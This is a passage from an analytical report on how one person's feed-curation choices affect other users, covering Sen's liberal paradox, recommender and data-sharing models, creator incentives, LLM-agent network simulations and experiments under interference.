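
Choosing the first option would mean preferring (1,0) to (0,1), as Ann does. Researchers could vary the number of posts in the respondent's own feed to find out how many a person would put up with. They should also vary how many other users the choice affects, because someone who wouldn't put up with the posts for the sake of one stranger might for the sake of a million.

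To separate the motives, researchers could tell some respondents that the posts have no effect on the other user, others that the posts make that user unhappy, and others that they make that user more likely to harass people. It would help to carry out some of the choices, since a hypothetical sacrifice costs nothing. (What users would pay to change everyone's use of a platform is a related question, but it concerns how much people use a service and not what it shows them.)

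The conflict also requires somebody like Ben, so a survey would also need to ask people who enjoy the posts whether they would give them up to make an unwilling stranger see them. People like Ben are probably rarer than people like Ann, at least among strangers.

### How often the conflict would arise

Without such data, researchers have estimated how often Sen's conflict would arise if people's preferences were random. In *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*, Dougherty and Edward cite an early count by the economist Julian Blau for two people and four states. If we allow ties, each person can rank the four states in 75 ways, so there are 75², or 5,625, possible pairs of rankings. Only four of these pairs cause a conflict.

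The proof of Sen's theorem for pairs with no state in common shows why there are four combinations. If Ruth prefers x to y and Tom prefers z to w, only one complete ranking for each of them produces a cycle. Each could instead have preferred the other state in their pair, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 combinations.

Blau expected conflicts to become rarer as groups grow. Dougherty and Edward found the opposite in simulations. In their basic model, each person and each of 50 social states is a random point in a square, and people prefer the states closest to them. The program gives each person the final say over a number of randomly chosen pairs, never the same pair to two people. It then checks whether these rights and the Pareto principle together give a consistent ranking. The table shows how often they didn't, in 500,000 trials:

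| Number of people | 1 pair each | 10 pairs each | 20 pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 67.6% | 94.7% |
| 41 | 27.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 70.3% | 100% | 100% |

The high figures for large groups have little to do with the Pareto principle. On average, all members of a three-person group agreed on about 432 of the 1,225 pairs of states, while all members of a 41-person group agreed on fewer than four. Most of the conflicts in large groups were between rights, as expected when a program assigns rights at random, without regard to whose life the states concern.

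*The liberal paradox and the Pareto set* shows how much such estimates depend on the number of states. With a fixed number of people, the probability of the paradox approaches one as the number of states grows without limit. The probability approaches zero if the number of states grows in proportion to the number of people. This second result doesn't apply to feeds, because each additional user at least doubles the number of states.

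Another of Dougherty and Edward's simulations is closer to user sovereignty. Three people each control one yes-or-no matter of their own, such as whether a clip appears in their feed. This gives eight states, and all 40,320 possible rankings of them are equally likely in the simulation. A conflict arose in 66.6% of trials.

That figure seems alarming, but random rankings include many strange preferences. We can see this by counting the cases for two users and one clip. If there are no ties, each user has 24 possible rankings, which makes 576 combinations, and 124 of them (22%) produce a cycle:

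- In 72, the rights conflict without the Pareto principle, as in the music video example, where one person wants the feeds to match and the other wants them to differ.
- In 48, one person knows what they want in their own feed whatever the other sees, but the other person's wish depends on what the first one sees.
- In 4, both know what they want in their own feed whatever the other sees, as Ann and Ben do.

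So fewer than 1% of the combinations resemble the sermon example.

If we allow only separable preferences, each user has eight possible rankings, and the same 4 cases are now out of 64, or about 6%. But this calculation assumes that half of all users care more about the other person's feed than about their own. Let s be the actual share of such users. A conflict requires both people to be among them, which has a probability of s². Each must also want the opposite of what the other has chosen for their own feed. If opinions are independent and evenly split, this has a probability of one quarter, so

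probability of a conflict = s² / 4.

This gives 1 in 16 pairs of users if s is 50%, but 1 in 1,600 if s is 5%. The question about accepting five unwanted posts a day would help estimate s.

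## How one person's feed choice reaches other people: channels and models

The estimate of s² / 4 counts only conflicts between people who care about each other's feeds for their own sake. But Ann's settings can change what Ben sees even if neither has any opinion about the other's feed. Two formulas show why:

feedᵢ = F(settingsᵢ, pool)

pool = G(settings₁, settings₂, …, settingsₙ)

F is the software that builds user i's feed. The pool is everything the software draws on: the posts people have written, their likes and reports, the links between accounts, and the models trained on all this. G is the messier process by which everyone's settings shape the pool over time. Only Ann controls her settings, but her feed also depends on the pool, and therefore on everyone else's settings.

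The sermon example left out the pool by assuming that Ben saw the clip whenever he allowed it. On a real service, a filter can block a post whatever other people do, but no setting can show a post that nobody wrote or that the software never found. User sovereignty therefore gives people more control over what they avoid than over what they receive.

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a paper on simulated social networks, contains a small working example of a shared pool. For a post with more likes than dislikes, the score is

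score = log₁₀(likes − dislikes) + time of posting / 800

with time in seconds. The software adds a random number to each score, drawn separately for each user, and shows that user the twenty highest posts. Feeds therefore differ, but everybody's likes go into all of them. If a post's net likes rise tenfold, its score rises by 1, as much as if its author had posted it 800 seconds later. With the amount of randomness in the paper, this raises the odds that the post outranks a given rival in any one feed by about 22%.

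### Learning from other people's data

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from what other people liked. Suppose a service has five users and three kinds of video, and has to decide what to show Ruth next.

| User | Cycling | Bike repair | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | liked | not seen | not seen |
| Tom | liked | liked | – |
| Ines | liked | liked | – |
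| Ben | liked | – | liked |
| Ann | – | liked | – |

Ruth has liked only cycling videos, so the service recommends the kind of video most similar to those. It measures the similarity of two kinds by dividing the number of users who liked both by the number who liked at least one. The similarity is 2/5, or 0.40, for cycling and repair, and 1/4, or 0.25, for cycling and cooking, so the service shows Ruth a repair video.

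Now Tom tells the service to stop using his data. *Protecting the 'Stop Using My Data' Right through Blockchain-assisted Evidence Generation* (2024) explains that after such a request, the service must revise its table of similarities until nothing in it depends on that person's history. Without Tom, the similarity between cycling and repair falls to 1/4 and the similarity between cycling and cooking rises to 1/3, so Ruth gets a cooking video, although she changed none of her settings.

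A click can do the same. If Tom stays and Ines likes a cooking video, cooking's similarity to cycling rises to 2/4, or 0.50, which is higher than repair's 0.40. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024), a review of methods for removing data from recommenders, describes this as a general difficulty, because changing one data point can affect several users' recommendations.

One person's data matters a great deal in a system with five users, but in one with fifty million it would rarely change anybody's next video, except perhaps in a niche with only a handful of fans. Many people acting together can have a larger effect. *Data Leverage* (2020) discusses "data strikes", in which people withhold or delete their data to put pressure on a company, and notes that heavy users have a disproportionate influence. A strike that made recommendations worse would also affect users who never joined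 it.

This channel often benefits other people. The service could make Ruth's first recommendation only because Tom and Ines had let it learn from them. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses users who coordinate their behaviour to amplify certain content, and derives conditions under which this coordination makes recommendations fit users' interests better overall. Under those conditions, a platform that aims for accurate personalization can also gain.

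But Tom may also reveal something Ruth wanted to keep private. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that gives users money or free services in exchange for their data. Users' characteristics are correlated, so one person's data helps the platform predict another person's characteristics. The paper measures "leaked information" about a person by how much the shared data reduces the platform's average squared error in predicting that person's characteristics.

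Suppose a platform wants to predict the same characteristic for Ann and Ben. The characteristic has a variance of 1 for each person, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Each person's data also contains random noise with a variance of 1. If only Ann shares her data, the leaked information is 0.50 about her and 0.405 about Ben, so the platform learns 81% as much about him as about her.

Once Ann has shared her data, Ben has less left to protect. Suppose each unit of leaked information is worth 1 to the platform and costs the person it is about 2 in lost privacy, so that it would be best if nobody shared. Ben would want at least 1.00 for his data if Ann kept hers private, but he will accept 0.44 if she shares. The same is true of Ann, so the platform can get both sets of data by offering each of them 0.44. This leaks 0.63 units of information about each person, which costs each of them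 1.25 in privacy. After the payment, each is 0.81 worse off than if neither had shared, while the platform gains only 0.37.

This result depends on what Ann and Ben expect of each other. At a price of 0.44, Ann would refuse if she thought Ben would refuse too. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the outcome it prefers when several are stable among users. Two neighbours might manage to refuse together, but a million strangers seem much less likely to.

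More generally, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the market is efficient if the people who value their privacy more than the platform values their data have information that is uncorrelated with everyone else's. If even one of them has information correlated with that of someone who values privacy less, the market is inefficient when the first group values privacy strongly enough. In some cases, closing the market would be an improvement. Competition between platforms doesn't fix the inefficiency and may make it worse. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a mediator could transform people's data before the platform gets it, removing whatever it reveals about others.

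For feeds, this means that Ben's decision not to let a service profile him protects him less if people like him let it profile them, because their data helps it make predictions about him. In the model, a better prediction of Ben is a loss to him, but he might be glad of it if the service used it to show him better videos. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) finds both harms and benefits to others when people consent to targeted advertising, since firms can also use the data to develop products that help them. It concludes that it would be difficult to say which effect is larger.

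### What creators find worth making

People who post for a living make what feeds reward. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, describe each post by how much it contains of several qualities, and each user by how much they value those qualities. The platform shows each user the post with the highest value for them. A creator's profit is

profit = number of users won − (size of the post)^β

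where the size measures how much of the qualities the post contains in total, and β, which is at least 1, determines how steeply costs rise with size.

Suppose 50 users care only about cycling and 50 only about local history. Let c and h be the amounts of cycling and history in a post of size 1, so that c² + h² = 1. If β is 2 or less, there is an equilibrium in which all creators make the same blend. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this blend maximizes the product of all users' values, here c⁵⁰ × h⁵⁰. That product is largest when c² equals the share of users who want cycling, so with an even split c and h are both about 0.71.

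Now suppose 30 history fans change their settings so that the service treats them as cycling fans. Creators respond by making posts with c = 0.89 and h = 0.45. Although the other 70 people keep their settings, the 20 remaining history fans get 37% less of what they want from a post of the same size, and the 50 original cycling fans get 26% more.

Blends make sense only when they are cheap. To give both groups a value of 1, a creator needs a post of size √2. If β is 3, that costs about 2.8, whereas two separate posts of size 1 cost 2 in total. With two groups of equal size, creators start to specialize when β exceeds

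2 / (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two groups' tastes. For groups with nothing in common, θ is 90 degrees and the threshold is 2. At 60 degrees it is 4, because a single post can please both groups more easily.

Specialization protects the history fans from changes in demand for cycling, but they still depend on one another. If N users all want the same thing, no creator will put more than N^(1/β) into a post, because the effort would outweigh the gain even if the post won all of them. With β = 3, an audience of 64 supports posts of up to size 4. If 37 of them leave, the other 27 get worse posts, because they support a size of only up to 3. Every newcomer makes it more worthwhile to serve those already there. In *Republic.com 2.0*, a 2007 Carnegie Council talk, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains Chris Anderson's idea of the "long tail" in similar terms, saying that in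 a massive market, even goods that hardly anyone wants can find enough buyers to be profitable.

Creators may gain more from specialization than users do. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, creators earn no profit when they all make the same kind of post, but can profit when they specialize, because there is less competition within each kind. Acharya and Vangala (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, also find that creators who compete for engagement each specialize in a single feature.

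The platform's own settings also affect how much one person's feed choice affects others. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which creators compete for a fixed amount of attention and a "temperature" determines how much randomness the platform adds to its recommendations. Suppose a niche post scores 1 for Ruth and a general one scores 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, she sees the niche post 99% of the time, so creators have reason to make posts for people like her. At a temperature of 1, she sees it 62% of the time. High temperatures push creators towards posts for the average user, so each person's settings affect everyone to the extent that they shift that average.

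Both models take users' tastes as given, so neither simulates people changing their settings. My example compares two populations and assumes that creators have had time to adjust. Hron and colleagues also assume that creators know everything about users and can make exactly the post they want, though they concede that the second assumption is perhaps the least realistic.

Creators do respond to feeds, however. Hron and colleagues cite a change Facebook made to its ranking in 2018. Afterwards, Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, warned that the feed was boosting junk and divisive posts, and negative political messages increased in Poland. But that change applied to everybody at once. A creator wouldn't notice one user's filter, so this channel should matter mainly when many people make similar choices.

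### What people pass on

If Tom relies on Ruth's reposts for news from their old school and she filters out school posts, they disappear from his feed too, because she can't repost what she doesn't see.

A simple model shows how such effects multiply. Suppose everyone has 90 followers, no two people share a follower, and each person who sees a post reposts it with a probability of 1%. On average, each viewer brings in R = 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 more viewers. If we count the original viewer, the expected audience is

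1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

or 10 people. If one third of all users filter out posts of this kind, R falls to 0.6 and the audience to 2.5. A third of the users made a choice about their own feeds, and the audience shrank by three quarters. Many of the missing viewers would have been happy to see the post. The total reach of a post is therefore more than a count of the people willing to see it, since some of them get it only if others pass it on.

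Whether this is good depends on the post, since the same mechanism slows both false rumours and flood warnings. It also makes one person's careful curation useful to others, because someone who follows good sources and reposts their best material saves followers the trouble of finding it.

Reposts also affect who follows whom. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, point out that people discover new accounts when accounts they already follow repost them. Ruth's filter therefore influences both which posts reach Tom now and whom he follows later.

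### Shared experience and the Daily Me

The best-known argument that private filtering harms the public is in Sunstein's *Republic.com* (2001). Sunstein criticized the "Daily Me", a newspaper containing only the teams, issues and opinions its one reader had chosen, which the technologist Nicholas Negroponte had welcomed. He argued that a democracy needs citizens to run into things they didn't choose and to have some experiences in common. Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* reports his view that newspapers, magazines, radio and television supplied both in the twentieth century, much as streets and parks do.

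The common experiences matter most here because one person can't create them alone. Ruth can add opposing views to her feed if she wants to be surprised. But if she watches a presidential debate that no one she knows has seen, she has nobody to discuss it with, whatever her feed settings are.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (2000), in *Solidarity in Consumption*, call something a solidarity good if it is worth more to each person when more people enjoy it. The Super Bowl is one of their examples. An exclusivity good, such as a quiet holiday resort, is worth less when others have it too, and the value of a solitary good, such as a morning cup of coffee, doesn't depend on whether others have it. In the music video example, the video was a solidarity good for Ann and an exclusivity good for Ben.

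Suppose each of 100 users can watch a debate, giving up 3 points' worth of entertainment and getting 0.05 points for every other user who watches. If everyone watches, each is 1.95 points better off than if nobody did. If nobody watches, anyone who watched alone would lose 3 points. Both situations are stable because no one gains by switching alone. But if everyone is watching and 40 people filter out politics for reasons of their own, each of the remaining 60 gets only 2.95 points from the other 59, so they would rather stop too, leaving the debate with no audience.

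With the sermon, Ann and Ben each had a best choice, to filter or to watch, that didn't depend on what the other did, so only an enforceable deal or the fear of retaliation could help. With the debate, people are content to watch as long as enough others do, so a service could help just by showing it to everyone once, or by telling them how many people plan to watch. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit likewise think that governments may only need to help people reach the better outcome, which can then sustain itself. Even if people should have some experiences in common, it remains open which ones. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit add that some solidarity goods are bad, such as illegal drugs, and that people sometimes bully others into joining in.

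Solidarity goods can also involve both material externalities and nosy preferences. If Ruth skips the debate and Tom loses a conversation about it, his loss doesn't depend on his opinion of her feed. But Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit emphasize the pleasure people get from the fact that others are enjoying the same thing, even when they are alone. If Tom watches by himself and enjoys knowing that Ruth is watching too, he has a preference about what she sees. That preference is friendly, but it is nosy by this report's definition. Anyone who discounts Ann's distaste for Ben's sermons needs a reason to treat Tom's pleasure differently, so Sunstein's case is safer if it rests on the lost conversation.

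Several critics replied that Sunstein had overstated the change. Jacobs, in *Different Media*, noted that Yahoo, AOL and MSN had each reached more than 45% of the internet audience in March 2001. He argued that these sites offered common experiences and unexpected encounters just as newspapers did. A reviewer in Nieman Reports objected that large news organizations' websites were drawing millions of readers. Others pointed out that the shared experiences of the broadcast era were mainly those of the majority and often left out the concerns of minorities.

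The last reply is the most damaging to the claim that people have lost a common world. Shared exposure was never universal, and Jacobs's own figures are consistent with more than half of internet users having missed any one of the three sites. But an audience doesn't have to be universal for its decline to matter, as the example with 100 users shows. Jacobs's argument is also dated, because a portal's front page gave its visitors something in common, whereas two people who open the same app today may see none of the same posts.

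### People who are the subject of a post

Suppose someone posts a false claim that Ines, who runs a bakery, puts rat poison in her bread. Ines can filter the post out of her feed, but unlike her customers, she already knows the claim is false. The harm to her depends on how many customers see the post, and therefore on other people's settings. Filtering may even make things worse for her, because she won't find out why customers have stopped coming.

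Filters that other people choose for their own reasons can protect her. If half of her customers filter out gossip, she should lose roughly half as many of them as she would if none did.

Filters are much less effective against threats. Suppose the post gives Ines's home address and asks someone to attack her. Of 1,000 users who might see it, 10 would consider doing so, and the other 990 find such posts repellent. If everyone filters by taste, user sovereignty cuts the post's reach by 99%, but the 10 who might attack her still see it. Hogg and colleagues complain that hiding harassment from its target does little good, and the same applies to hiding it from other people who would never act on it.

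This is the clearest case against treating a feed as purely personal. It requires only that posts can be about people who don't read them, and it doesn't depend on how recommenders learn or what creators earn. No setting in Ines's own feed could solve the problem, so a service has to either remove the post for everyone or leave her exposed.

### Reports and replies that never come

People who dislike falsehoods are often the ones who report them and answer them. If they filter the falsehoods out, they stop doing either.

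Suppose 500 sceptics see a false health claim and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that the platform gets at least one report is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99%. If nine tenths of the sceptics filter out such posts, only 50 still see the claim and the chance falls to 39%. The remaining audience is now mostly people inclined to believe the claim, and they see fewer replies correcting it.

It isn't clear how much such replies achieve. *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022), a review, cites a study of 9 million users who followed conspiracy theories, in which as few as 1.2% interacted with fact-checks aimed at them. People may read a correction without interacting with it, but the figure suggests that committed believers lose little when sceptics leave, though undecided readers may lose more.

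Replies that correct a post can also spread it. In the scoring rule of *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, each comment counts as a like for the post above it, whatever the comment says. A false post with 10 net likes that attracts 90 angry corrections gains a full point, as if it had appeared 13 minutes later. A sceptic who filters out the post withholds a correction but also avoids promoting it. Which effect matters more depends on how the platform ranks posts, which the sceptic usually doesn't know. A platform has no reason to count reports in a post's favour, so a service that makes filtering easy could ask users to report a post when they filter it out.

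### Simulations of many separate choices

The channels can reinforce each other. If Ruth unfollows Tom, she sees and reposts less of what he likes, her followers discover fewer accounts like his, and creators get less reward for making posts he enjoys. Researchers simulate many users at once to study how these effects combine over time.

One older approach gives simulated users simple rules. In *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (2019), users' opinions shift towards the posts they see, and users unfollow accounts they disagree with. Together, these rules speed up the division of the network into like-minded groups, although no rule gives users the goal of dividing the network and each user decides only whom to follow. The paper describes all models of this kind as extreme simplifications, and its rules already include a preference for agreement.

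Larooij and Törnberg replaced the rules with a language model. They created 500 agents, each with a description based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a large political survey. GPT-4o-mini determined what each agent posted and reposted and whom it followed over 10,000 steps. Each agent's feed had five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts that the software chose from other accounts.

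The agents formed a divided and unequal network. Of the follower links among agents on the two political sides, only about 8% crossed from one side to the other (calculated from the paper's index of segregation). The most popular tenth of agents had 75–80% of all followers. Agents with stronger partisan views had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes to the platform. Showing strangers' posts newest first, instead of by popularity, cut the largest follower count from 203 to 56 but strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. Favouring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning raised the share of links across party lines to about 13% and weakened partisans' advantage, but attention became more concentrated. Showing more posts from the other side had little effect, because agents kept engaging with their own side.

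They go too far in concluding that these problems arise even without recommendation algorithms, since half of each feed in the basic version came from a popularity ranking. The version that showed the newest posts first is a better test. The network stayed just as divided in that version, which supports their claim about division. But inequality fell sharply, so the ranking must have caused much of the inequality in the basic version.

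Later work casts doubt on the claim about division, because the result depended heavily on how the agents were described. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, used the same simulated platform but removed a few partisan sentences from the agents' descriptions, such as those stating which party they identified with, whom they had voted for and which politicians they loved or hated. The agents kept their ideology and their views on the main issues. With the full descriptions, the network was almost completely segregated. Without the partisan sentences, cross-party links approached the levels found on the real Twitter, where 21.5% of the connections among a group of American legislators crossed party lines.

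Michailidis and colleagues suggest that when researchers put a survey answer into an agent's description, the agent treats it as an instruction. Someone who told an interviewer which party they supported may hardly think about it while scrolling, but the agent acts as if it always mattered. Adding hobbies and other non-political details didn't help. No version matched all the real-world figures, so matching one of them is weak evidence that the agents behave like people.

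A simulation's result can also come from how its feeds are programmed. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), another simulation with language-model agents, ranks posts higher if they match the reader's interests. The paper acknowledges that this choice alone could produce echo chambers, and varies the weights to check. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) relies less on assumptions about behaviour, because it uses an experiment with people to estimate how they click. It then simulates 250 users who use a ranking one after another. Each click changes the ranking, so early users affect what later ones see, as in the pool formula.

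Other simulations deliberately leave out the shared pool. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 agents feeds drawn at random from a fixed collection of real posts. In the unmodified feed, news made up 1.1% of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows. Adding two news posts at random positions raised the share to 7.6%, and putting the same two posts near the top raised it to 40.8%. If people behaved at all like this, a person's ranking settings would strongly affect what they pass on. But one agent's repost never reached another agent's feed, so the study can't show what happens after a post is passed on.

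None of these language-model simulations lets agents choose their own ranking. Larooij and Törnberg changed the platform for everyone, and Li and colleagues assigned agents to conditions. A simulation of user sovereignty would let some agents choose a filter, leave the rest on the default, and measure how the feeds of the agents on the default change as the share choosing a filter grows from 1% to 50%. It would need to be run with several kinds of agent description, since Michailidis and colleagues found that removing a few sentences from the descriptions can change the result greatly on the same platform.

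## Experiments that measure effects on people other than the chooser

Results from simulated users may not hold for real people, so it is better to study real people where possible. The standard method is to switch a filter on for randomly chosen users and compare them with users without it. This works as long as each person's feed affects only that person. If feeds also affect other people, the comparison can miss the filter's effect or even get its direction wrong.

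### How comparing individuals can mislead

In the example of the leaked exam answers, each of three classmates gains 1 point by seeing the answers and loses 2 points for each other classmate who sees them. Suppose a researcher shows the post with the answers to one randomly chosen student in each of many such classes. That student ends up with 1 point and the other two with −2 each, so the post seems to be worth 3 points to a student who sees it, compared with one who doesn't. But if the school then shows it to everybody, each student ends up with −3, compared with 0 if nobody had seen it.

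The size of the effect, and even its direction, depends on the comparison:

| Who sees the answers | Compared with | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| One student in a class | a classmate who doesn't see them | 1 − (−2) = 3 |
| One student in a class | a student in a class where nobody sees them | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Every student in a class | a student in a class where nobody sees them | −3 − 0 = −3 |

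The first figure is too high because the student who sees the answers harms the classmates they are compared with. The second is what a student gains from their own choice. The third is what happens if everyone makes that choice. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), a paper on testing recommenders, calls the third the "global treatment effect", the difference between giving all users one algorithm and giving them all the other. Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's assignment affects another person's outcome, and the standard comparison assumes there is none.

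On a platform with 100 million users, an experiment on a few thousand people usually gives something close to the second figure. People in the comparison group rarely interact with the people who got the filter, so the filter barely changes their feeds. The experiment then gives a sound estimate of the filter's effect on its user. But if each filter makes other people worse off by 4 points in total, spread over thousands of them, the experiment will not show it.

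Interference can also make a helpful setting look bad. Suppose a service offers a "surprise me" setting that shows unfamiliar videos. Users who turn it on lose 1 point because they dislike some of the videos. The service uses their reactions to improve everybody's feed, by 3 points if all users have the setting on and by 1.5 if half do. In a test on half the users, those with the setting gain 0.5 points and those without it gain 1.5, so the setting appears to leave users 1 point worse off. If everyone turned it on, everyone would gain 2 points. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* traces this kind of error to the shared feedback loop, in which both groups' behaviour trains the software that serves both.

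A recent field experiment had the same problem. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed a randomly chosen 10% of users more videos in which celebrities told viewers to rest. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and both stayed higher for several weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the software had rarely shown these users celebrity videos before, learned from their reactions that many of them liked such videos, and went on recommending similar ones.

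The platform pools its training data, so data from the 10% may also have changed the feeds of the other 90%. Luo and colleagues therefore call their estimates lower bounds, which assumes that both groups moved in the same direction. If use rose by 3% in the first group and by 1% in the second, the comparison would show only 2%. The platform chose the boost in this experiment, but a user who subscribes to a list of celebrity videos produces the same kind of training data.

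### Assigning whole groups

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by assigning people who affect one another to the same condition. In the exam example, they would show the answers to every student in some classes and to none in others, which gives the correct figure of −3.

Online experiments may use regions as the groups. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026) describes a test of a new recommender for a dating app in Japan. All users in the Kanto area, around Tokyo, got the new version, and users in the Kansai and Tokai areas kept the old one. If the researchers had assigned versions user by user, people with the new version might have sent their likes to candidates whom people with the old version would otherwise have seen. The candidates would also have received a different mix of likes. The distance between the areas largely prevents this, but the test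 provides only one comparison, between Kanto and the other two areas, so a local event or advertising campaign during the test could look like an effect of the software.

Where friendships cross every boundary, researchers can use software to divide the network into clusters of people who interact a lot. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou tried this when testing changes meant to increase video sharing. According to *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026), it ran two versions of the same test at once on a 2% sample of its users. One assigned individuals to experimental groups, and the other assigned whole clusters. Kuaishou then measured the proportion of shares that went to people in the same experimental group. The higher this proportion, the less the groups affect each other.

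No division into clusters keeps all of people's contacts together. Suppose that 60% of each person's contacts are in the same cluster and that half of all clusters get a filter. In a filtered cluster, about 80% of a person's contacts have the filter (the 60%, plus half of the remaining 40%), compared with about 20% in an unfiltered cluster. The difference is 60 percentage points, but giving everyone the filter would raise the share from 0 to 100%. If effects on others are proportional to the number of contacts with the filter, the experiment misses two fifths of them.

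Clusters also require more people, because friends resemble each other and a second friend tells researchers less than a stranger would. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same cluster. An experiment that assigns individuals needs about 35,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of only 0.01, it needs about 104,000. A platform could arrange this easily, but researchers who have to recruit and pay each participant could not.

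The most useful version for studying user sovereignty has two stages. Researchers first decide at random what share of each cluster will get a filter, say 10% in some and 50% in others, and then choose the individuals at random. They then compare people *without* the filter across the two kinds of cluster, where any difference must come from other people's filters. In the exam example, a student who doesn't see the answers gets 0, −2 or −4 points when none, one or both of the classmates see them, so this comparison measures the loss of 2 points for each classmate who does.

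Another method, the "switchback" experiment, switches a setting on and off for everyone in alternating periods. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) draws on research about switchback and two-stage experiments. Switchbacks suit effects that disappear quickly. They are less suitable for feeds, because people who start following an account during one period usually still follow it in the next.

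### Parallel markets, random votes and encouraged friends

Researchers who build their own platform can run several copies of it, as Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did for the Music Lab experiment in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. The 14,341 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. Some chose without information about other people. The rest entered one of eight "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants there had downloaded each song.

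All the worlds offered the same songs to similar people, so a song that became a hit in one and flopped in another owed much of its success to the people who happened to arrive early. Making the download counts more prominent widened the gap between hits and flops and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly. People in the same world influenced one another, so each world counts as a single observation of how a market develops, and the findings rest on fewer observations than there were participants.

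Music Lab shows that choices people make for themselves can change what later users choose, even when nobody intends it. But it doesn't show that the later users were worse off. A listener who picks a popular song may enjoy it just as much, or save time by not having to search.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, isolated the effect of a single vote. On a news site where users rate each other's comments, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with a fake positive vote, a fake negative vote or neither. A positive vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote positively and raised the final rating by 25% on average. A negative vote had no lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it. Because the experiment randomized comments instead of people, it captured how one person's vote affects all later users. A user who filters out a type of post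 also stops voting on it, and losing an early positive vote may lower such a post's final rating by more than one point.

A third approach is to apply the treatment to a person's friends and measure the person's behavior. In *Estimating Peer Effects in Networks with Peer Encouragement Designs*, Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016) randomly encouraged some Facebook users' friends to respond more to posts. The users who received the responses went on to give more feedback to others and to continue posting. Without the random encouragement, it would be hard to tell whether feedback makes people post or active posters attract more feedback. The researchers found that estimates from ordinary observational data were often far off, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

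The same design would work for curation choices. A service could offer a filter to a random selection of Ruth's friends and measure what she sees, how many replies she gets and whether she keeps posting. Judging by the Facebook study, a filter that stopped Ruth's friends from responding to her posts would probably make her post less.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave a platform

Leaving a platform altogether is the most drastic way to control what it shows you. In experiments for *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked college students how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They also asked how much each student would pay, or would need to be paid, to have everyone's accounts deactivated, including their own. The answers could have real consequences, so students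 had a reason to be honest.

In Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 draft, users needed an average of $59 to leave TikTok by themselves and $47 to leave Instagram. Yet they were willing to *pay* an average of $28 and $10, respectively, for everyone to leave. If we set the value of being the only one to leave at zero, these figures imply the following:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only this student leaves | $0 | $0 |
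| Everyone stays | $59 | $47 |
| Everyone leaves | $87 | $57 |

Researchers usually measure a product's value to its users by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By this measure, four weeks of TikTok is worth $59 to the average user. But being without TikTok while others have it is $87 worse for that user than nobody having it, so the $59 largely reflects how unpleasant it is to be left out. The published version of the study reaches the same conclusion, with both platforms studied having a positive value by the standard measure and a negative value once the effects on people who don't use them are included.

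This is close to the problem Ann and Ben had with the sermon. Each student does best by staying if the others stay, yet students would on average pay for a different outcome. But Ann and Ben *both* preferred the alternative, while some students may not, even if the average student does. Suppose three students value a joint departure at $100, $50 and −$66. The average is $28, but the third student would be worse off. The departure would be a Pareto improvement only if the first two paid the third at least $66, which they could afford. So the study shows that free choices can produce a result with a negative average value for the people who chose it, but not that everyone would be better off without the platform.

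Whether a joint departure from TikTok would need enforcement depends on how much a student would value the app after the others had left. If being the only student still on it were worth more than $87, every student would be tempted to come back, and the departure would have to be enforced, like Ann and Ben's deal. If it were worth less, students would be content to stay away once enough of them had gone, like the audience for the debate. A social network with nobody else on it seems unlikely to be worth much, although TikTok would still have videos from the rest of the world.

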